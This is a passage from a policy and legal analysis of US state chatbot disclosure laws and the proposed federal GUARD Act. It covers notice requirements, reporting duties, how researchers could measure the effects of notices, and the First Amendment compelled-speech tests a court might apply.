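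Other laws deal only with therapy. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count at least eight, beginning with Nevada, Utah and Illinois. Nevada bars companies from representing that an AI system can provide mental health care, and Illinois bars AI from providing therapy. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before first use, whenever a user asks, and at the start of an interaction if the user has been away for more than seven days. Someone who uses the chatbot at least once a week therefore needn't be reminded unless they ask. Utah's rule has applied since May 2025, longer than New York's.

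Two more laws that protect professional titles took effect on 1 January 2026. California's AB 489 covers wording that implies a chatbot's advice comes from a licensed health professional. According to JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI*, Oregon's HB 2748 aims to stop an AI from posing as a nurse.

### How these laws would fit with the GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would leave state laws in force if they are "at least as protective" of users. That test is simple to apply to a law that is stricter in every respect, but few of the existing notice laws are. New York's law is stricter than the reported text in requiring a repeat notice every three hours, but looser in requiring no more than one opening notice a day, and it covers fewer products. A court might compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Either way, a company could comply with both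 by showing a notice at the start of each conversation and again every three hours.

The hourly reminders for minors would lose much of their purpose under the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors. They would still matter for products that count as companions under state law but not under the GUARD Act, such as a general assistant in Connecticut or Washington.

Congress's choice among rival proposals affects how much anyone can learn by comparing states. The GUARD Act would require an opening notice nationwide but preserve the differences between states in how often companies must repeat it. The House companion bill would require a repeat every 30 minutes nationwide, so the states' longer intervals would hardly matter. A federal law that overrode the state rules would end the comparison before most of the state rules had been in force for a year.

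### What companies show, and who checks

Bores, who supported New York's law, told Gothamist that people know a companion is an AI but start to treat it as human, and that the reminder "interrupts that process" (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). The governor's announcement, carried in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the duty under the heading "Interrupt extended use". This theory differs from Hawley's complaint about chatbots designed to seem human. If it is right, the notice should shorten sessions and weaken attachment even among people who were never deceived. Researchers could test both effects.

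The laws leave the form of the notice largely to companies. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* notes that Washington does not specify where the notice must appear or exactly what it must contain. A company might defend either a dismissible card or a line of grey text as "clear and conspicuous", but users would probably respond to them differently. A study that records only whether a state has a law would average those responses together.

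Companies also have reasons to show notices where no law requires them. The law firm Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to notify users in California even if many would realise they are not talking to a human, because the law's reasonable-person test is unclear and users can sue. An unnecessary notice costs almost nothing, while an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

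Neither Eichen and Leong nor Tobey and colleagues report an enforcement action over a missing notice, though New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. They also report no measurement of how people's use changed after a law took effect. The larger public cases were brought on other grounds. Arizona's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns claims about ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney General, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). Arizona has no companion chatbot law because its governor vetoed one in 2026. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI for penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes a €5 million fine against Replika in Europe, which came under data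 protection law.

An investigator could easily check for a notice in New York by opening an account there, keeping a conversation going for a little over three hours and recording what appeared. Checking Washington's hourly rule is harder, because the rule applies only if the company knows that the user is a minor or directs the product to minors. A company that never asks for a user's age may have to give that user only the adult reminders.

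### What the required reports will contain

The figures that several states will publish from 2027 are about suicide prevention. From 1 July 2027, companies must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention their protocols and the number of times they referred users to crisis services in the preceding calendar year. The report may include "only" the information listed in the statute, so a company could not use it to submit data on notices or session lengths. Washington requires companies to publish their referral counts, and Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Rhode Island also require counts in some form.

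Oregon requires companies to post a report by 31 December each year on referrals from the preceding calendar year. Read literally, this requirement means that a report posted in December 2027 would cover 2026, before the law applied. That report could provide a useful baseline if companies counted referrals before the law required it.

Referral counts are a poor measure of whether a notice works. A company's count could rise because more users were in distress, its software got better at detecting distress, or it gained users. None of the three statutes requires companies to report how many users they have, so readers cannot turn the counts into rates.

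A newer California measure could produce better data. CalMatters reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on 10 September 2026 that will limit minors' time with chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyses the June version of SB 1119, one of two parallel bills on the subject. That version required annual independent audits and gave the attorney general until 1 January 2028 to set up a way for researchers to get anonymised, aggregated audit data. The audit rules would determine whether the data covered notices.

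The same version set default limits of one hour for a single conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. Under those defaults, a child could not reach SB 243's three-hour reminder in one conversation. The bill also amends the section of California law that contains that reminder, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026), and legislators revised the bill twice more in August. A hard limit is a much stronger measure than a notice, so once it applies, any fall in teenagers' use will be weak evidence of the notice's effect.

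### Comparing states before and after

Because the laws start on different dates, researchers could estimate their effects using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose average weekly use of a companion app in Washington falls from 10 hours in late 2026 to 9 hours in early 2027. In Idaho, where the law starts six months later, it falls from 10 hours to 9.5 over the same period. Half an hour of the fall happened in both states, perhaps because people were busier after the holidays, so the estimated effect of Washington's law is the remaining half hour. The estimate is sound only if use would have changed equally in both states without the law. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether use in the two states moved together in earlier months.

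Oregon and Washington are particularly useful to compare because they are neighbours and their laws take effect on the same day. Adults in Washington will get a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours, while adults in Oregon will get one only if the companion would otherwise pass for human. If adults' use of companions or attachment to them changes equally in both states, the extra notices probably have little effect. The comparison is weaker for minors because the laws differ in two ways. Washington will remind minors three times as often, but only Oregon requires the reminders to suggest a break, so either the frequency or the advice could explain a difference in outcomes.

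Company logs would allow a more precise test. If a reminder works by interrupting people, sessions in New York should end more often just after the three-hour mark than just before it, while sessions in a state without reminders should show no such increase. Nearly everything else about the users stays the same within those few minutes. The test would measure the effect of the interruption rather than the reminder's wording, and researchers would also need to check whether users soon came back.

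The biggest problem for all these comparisons is that companies may show the same notices in every state. A developer that builds a three-hour reminder for New York may find it simplest to show it to everyone. Users in Idaho would then see the same notices as users in Washington, and the estimated effect would be zero no matter how well the notices worked. A new law might also change only the size or timing of the disclaimers that Character.AI's users already see.

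The laws also contain rules other than the notices. For minors, Washington will prohibit companion chatbots from simulating loneliness when a user tries to leave, praising users excessively to build attachment, and mimicking romance. The steering trial suggests that changes in a chatbot's warmth can alter attachment, so a fall in attachment among Washington's teenagers might have nothing to do with the hourly notice. The effect of notices would be easier to isolate in Rhode Island because, according to Eichen and Leong, it has no separate rules for minors. But its law still combines the notices with a crisis protocol, and the state is small, so it would be hard to find enough companion users there to survey.

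Other events will overlap with the laws' start dates. Character.AI's sale is due to close just before five of the laws begin. The company had recently chosen to restrict minors' access to some features, and the Illinois Attorney General reports that the states fear a buyer could reverse this. A change that affected every state equally would cancel out of the comparison, but one that mainly affected minors would have a larger effect in states where more of the users are young. Lawsuits may also prompt companies to redesign their products at any time. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* put the number of lawsuits at 58 in the spring of 2026.

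A study could also miss a real effect because so few people see the reminders. If one session in fifty lasted three hours and the reminder ended a tenth of those, it would end one session in 500. That effect would be too small to detect in average use, although it might matter a good deal to those users. Researchers would have to focus on heavy users and identify them by their use before the law took effect, since the law itself could change who counts as heavy.

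Companies can retrieve session logs years later, but researchers have to ask users how attached they feel at the time. To compare attachment before and after the laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, researchers would need to survey users of companion chatbots in several states in December 2026 and survey the same people again in spring 2027.

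## What evidence a court would ask for

A chatbot company could ask a federal court to block the GUARD Act's notices as compelled speech, which is speech the government orders someone to make. The First Amendment limits such orders much as it limits censorship. Companies often sue before a law takes effect, so a judge might have to rule before researchers could compare users under the new state laws. The judge would apply one of three tests, and the gaps in the evidence matter more under some than under others.

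### From Zauderer to strict scrutiny

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without saying that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require the missing information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that, under this test, the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass when a court applies this test.

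The intermediate test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), covers other rules on commercial speech. The government must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Advertisements are the clearest example of commercial speech, but courts disagree about how far the category extends. Most other compelled speech faces strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive. The government must then have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

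The evidence the government needs depends on which test the court applies. Under *Zauderer*, it mainly has to show that people lack a fact that matters to them. Under *Central Hudson*, it has to show that the notice helps. Under strict scrutiny, it has to show that nothing less intrusive would serve the purpose.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made *Zauderer*'s lenient test harder to use. California required licensed clinics that counsel pregnant women against abortion to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to that notice, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". California also required unlicensed centres that counsel against abortion to say that they were not licensed medical facilities. That notice failed even under *Zauderer*, because California had shown only a hypothetical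 harm and the required text, in as many as 13 languages, could drown out a centre's own message.

The ruling on unlicensed centres is more relevant to chatbots because it concerned a short, true notice about professional status, for which California still needed evidence of a real problem.

Lower courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's notice about radiation from mobile phones. Courts later rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

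### Colorado's pop-ups and Texas's health warnings

The closest precedent is *NetChoice v. Weiser*, which concerns a Colorado law that would have required social media companies to give users under 18 information about how social media affects their health and developing brains. A company could either design its own messages under state standards or show a pop-up when a minor had used the platform for an hour in a day or was online between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The pop-up had to repeat at least every 30 minutes, the same interval as in the GUARD Act's introduced text.

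Judge William Martínez blocked the law on 6 November 2025, eight weeks before it was due to take effect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) explains that the messages were probably not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements, they did not refer to a particular product, and the companies had no economic reason to give them. The law also required companies to express a view on a matter of social and scientific concern. Martínez therefore applied strict scrutiny.

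Martínez accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people about the risks, but said the state could have delivered the messages itself or encouraged companies to do so voluntarily. Colorado replied that its own messages were no substitute for a warning at the point of use, but it offered no evidence that the companies' warnings would work better. Martínez doubted that a small improvement would have been enough.

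The 30-minute interval had almost no effect on this reasoning. Martínez wrote that details such as wording and frequency could not fix a law that required companies to speak at all, so a single pop-up would probably have failed too.

Colorado has appealed to the Tenth Circuit and filed its opening brief on 11 May 2026, according to NetChoice, the trade group that brought the case. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting Colorado. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reported that in mid-November NetChoice was still citing the Colorado law as blocked.

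In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024), the Fifth Circuit considered a Texas law that required pornographic websites to display health warnings on their landing page and every later page. Unlike Martínez, the court treated the warnings as a regulation of commercial speech, comparing the landing pages to "the entrance to a strip club". It still found the claims about pornography's effects too disputed for *Zauderer* and left the warnings blocked. The Supreme Court upheld the law's age checks in June 2025, but the warnings were not part of that appeal.

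A ruling on California's AI training-data law is more encouraging for the government. The law requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI sued to stop it. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, reasoning that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He still applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI might win later.

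The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. The Institute for Law & AI reports that xAI wants *Zauderer* limited to preventing deception in advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. A brief filed in July, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that the summaries are commercial speech and that *Zauderer* should apply.

| Case or law | Required message | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *NetChoice v. Weiser*, Colorado | Health information for minors on social media | Blocked; on appeal |
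| *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, Texas | Health warnings on adult sites | Fifth Circuit left them blocked |
| *xAI v. Bonta*, California | Summaries of AI training data | In force; on appeal |
| Minnesota | Mental health labels on social media | Apparently undecided |
| California, AB 56 | Health warnings on social media | Apparently undecided |
| New York, S4505 | Warnings about addictive features of social media | Apparently undecided |

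NetChoice brought all three undecided cases in 2026. MPR News (2026) reported the Minnesota suit in April and quoted the suicide-prevention group SAVE, which defends the labels and says the case is really about the technology industry's money. In its Minnesota complaint, NetChoice (2026) cites the Colorado ruling and *Chiles v. Salazar*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about a counsellor's talk therapy. Later in the Minnesota case, NetChoice argued that the labels would turn companies into "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) reported the California suit in October. NetChoice filed the New York suit on 13 November, and *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* (Mion, 2026) describes its First Amendment claim.

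Nobody appears to have challenged a chatbot notice law on these grounds. The list of NetChoice's lawsuits published with *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) contains no case with chatbots in its title, although New York's notice rule has applied for more than a year. Companies may have little reason to sue, since adding a line of text costs little and Character.AI already uses its disclaimers as a legal defence.

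### "This is an AI"

The notice that a chatbot is "an artificial intelligence system and not a human being" is factual. The Fifth Circuit treats a statement as uncontroversial if nobody disputes its truth in good faith and it is not integral to a live political or moral debate, and this notice meets both conditions. A notice that a chatbot cannot feel emotion might not, because people argue in good faith about what AI systems experience. That notice might do more to weaken users' attachment, but it would be harder to defend.

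A court would still have to decide whether the notice is commercial speech. The notice is not an advertisement, but unlike Colorado's messages, it refers to a particular product. Bernal's reasoning fits it well, because knowing that a machine is answering helps people decide how far to rely on the answer. The notice also describes how the product works, and Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more comfortable with such disclosures than with those that call a product harmful.

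If *Zauderer* applies, the government probably has enough evidence. Thongbue Wongbandue's death shows that the harm is real, and the *RealityTest* survey suggests that people are often unsure who is replying. The government would not have to prove that the notice changes behaviour as long as it defends the notice as a way to inform people. If it instead claimed that the notice reduces attachment or shortens sessions, as New York's governor says of that state's reminders, a judge could ask for proof, which no published study provides.

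The GUARD Act's findings don't help much with the first defence. As introduced, they described the harm that chatbots do to minors. The committee changed "chatbots" to "companions" throughout, as the U.S. Senate print shows, so the reported findings don't mention the general assistants that must also give the notices. They also don't mention adults, who would be the main readers of the notices on companions. Government lawyers could offer other evidence in court.

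Under *Central Hudson*, a company would probably cite the UK label experiment, in which almost everyone recognised an unlabelled chatbot. It could add that, for adults, California and the European Union require a notice only when people might be misled. That narrower rule makes it harder for the government to show, as it must, that its own is no more extensive than necessary. The government could answer that a universal notice adds only one sentence and avoids arguments over whom a particular persona would mislead.

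Strict scrutiny would be much harder to survive, but Martínez's alternatives work less well here than they did in Colorado. A public campaign can warn people that chatbots sometimes pose as humans, but it could not have told Wongbandue that Big sis Billie was a chatbot. A judge might suggest relying on the bill's ban on chatbots claiming to be human, but that mainly helps people who ask whether they are talking to one.

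The scope of the lawsuit could also affect the result. A company or trade group can challenge a law in all its applications, but it must show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that the Supreme Court criticised such broad challenges in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice met the standard in Colorado because every platform had to convey essentially the same contested message. The GUARD Act's notice is also uniform, but the need for it varies. It corrects a dangerous mistake on a messaging service but adds almost nothing to what users of an app sold as an AI companion already know. A companion company might therefore have a better chance of winning if it challenged the notice only as it applies to its own product.

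### "Does not provide medical services"

The non-professional notice is easier to challenge because many chatbots answer medical questions, and the notice is true of them only if "services" means the work of a licensed practitioner. A company could argue that *Zauderer* does not let Congress make it tell customers something they can see is false. A hospital that runs its own chatbot under a doctor's supervision could make that argument most strongly.

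The second half of the notice, that users should consult a licensed professional, is sensible advice, but *Zauderer* covers factual disclosures. Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend that legislators require facts instead of judgments and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. Whether people should rely on AI for some legal or medical questions is becoming such an issue, particularly for those who can't afford a professional.

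The government would also struggle to show that the notice addresses a proven problem. Pennsylvania's investigator found a chatbot that claimed a medical licence, but the bill's ban on such claims already covers that. The notice is for users who rely on a chatbot that has made no false claim. There is little data on how many of them mistake it for a professional, and in the most relevant experiment, warning people beforehand did not reduce their trust. After *NIFLA*, a judge could find the harm too speculative even under the lenient test.

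A notice that appeared only when a user asked for a diagnosis or described a crisis would be easier to defend, especially if Congress replaced the disputed sentence with a plain fact, such as "No licensed professional is reviewing this conversation". The law would still compel the company to speak, but the message would be true of the product and relevant to what the user was doing.

### How repetition adds to the burden

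One line at the start of a conversation takes up little space and leaves the company free to say what it likes afterwards, but a recurring notice interrupts the conversation, which in a companion app may be a story or a role play. A company could argue, as the pregnancy centres did, that the government's message drowns out its own. Whether a chatbot's replies count as the company's speech at all is unsettled. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case declined to hold that they did, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes the view that a chatbot, once designed, is "on its own". The notice is compelled speech either way, because the company has to deliver it.

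The evidence for repeating the notice is also weaker than the evidence for showing it once. Someone who read the first notice already knows the chatbot is not human, and will probably pay less attention to later ones because of habituation. The government would have to argue that people forget or that interruptions help, and it would need evidence from companion apps for either claim. The committee therefore made the non-human notice safer under *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* by dropping the 30-minute interval. The House bill still has the interval and would be easier to challenge.

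The committee kept the repetition requirement for the non-professional notice, which is less clearly factual than the non-human notice. The phrase "reasonably regular intervals" is a separate problem, because a company can't tell from it whether once an hour is enough. Since penalties can reach $250,000 per violation, a cautious company might interrupt its users more often than a court would require. Companies can challenge a law as unconstitutionally vague. NetChoice also made that claim in Colorado, but Martínez did not need to decide it.

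### What critics and supporters say about the notices

Most published criticism of the GUARD Act is not about the required disclosures. The Reason Foundation's main complaints, about privacy and parental rights, concern the identity checks in the introduced text. NetChoice also objected to identity checks, although its lawsuits suggest that it would oppose a government-written message too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation published its criticism in June 2026, after the Senate printed the reported text, but the title of its commentary is about children and AI companions, not the disclosures.

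The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that the bill's definitions could cover customer service tools, research tools such as Perplexity and the summaries in Google's search results. EFF was apparently reading the introduced text, since it refers to "human-like" responses, a phrase that the committee removed from the definition of an AI companion. Its objection to the age checks is now much weaker, because they apply only to companions, but the objection still applies to the notices. The reported definition of a chatbot remains broad enough to include many of those tools, so someone using an AI search summary might have to be told that it is not a human being and not a lawyer. A company could use such examples to argue that the rule is more extensive than necessary.

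The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, mentions New York's disclosure reminders in its criticism of state chatbot bills, but it mainly argues that the First Amendment bars the government from punishing chatbot output that officials consider false or harmful. That argument applies more directly to the GUARD Act's bans on chatbots posing as humans or professionals than to its required notices. The government has a good answer when a company deceives its customers, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, but its answer is weaker when a chatbot plays a fictional surgeon.

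Supporters mostly defend the notices as common sense. *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, a campaign page for the Senate and House bills, says the notices tell users they are dealing with a machine and not "a real person or professional". It also describes age checks for access to chatbots in general, which is true of the House bill but not of the reported Senate text. In the sponsors' announcement on Representative Moore's website, Janet Kelly of the Alliance for a Better Future says the bill would "preserve constitutional freedoms".

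The office of Representative Foushee, a sponsor, also cites a June 2025 health advisory from the American Psychological Association, which warns that teenagers are less likely than adults to question the accuracy or purpose of what a bot tells them. The advisory would help show that the harm is real, at least for teenagers who use general chatbots. It doesn't show that a notice would make them more careful, and Colorado lost partly because it had no evidence for a similar claim about its pop-ups.

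A court could also uphold the age checks, which critics have concentrated on, and strike down the recurring notice that a chatbot is not a licensed professional. The bill's severability clause would then leave the rest in force. The Supreme Court has accepted age checks for pornographic sites, and in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its limits on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis report and criticise the Sixth Circuit ruling in *netchoice*, their collection of Techdirt posts. But courts have blocked the health messages in Colorado and Texas.
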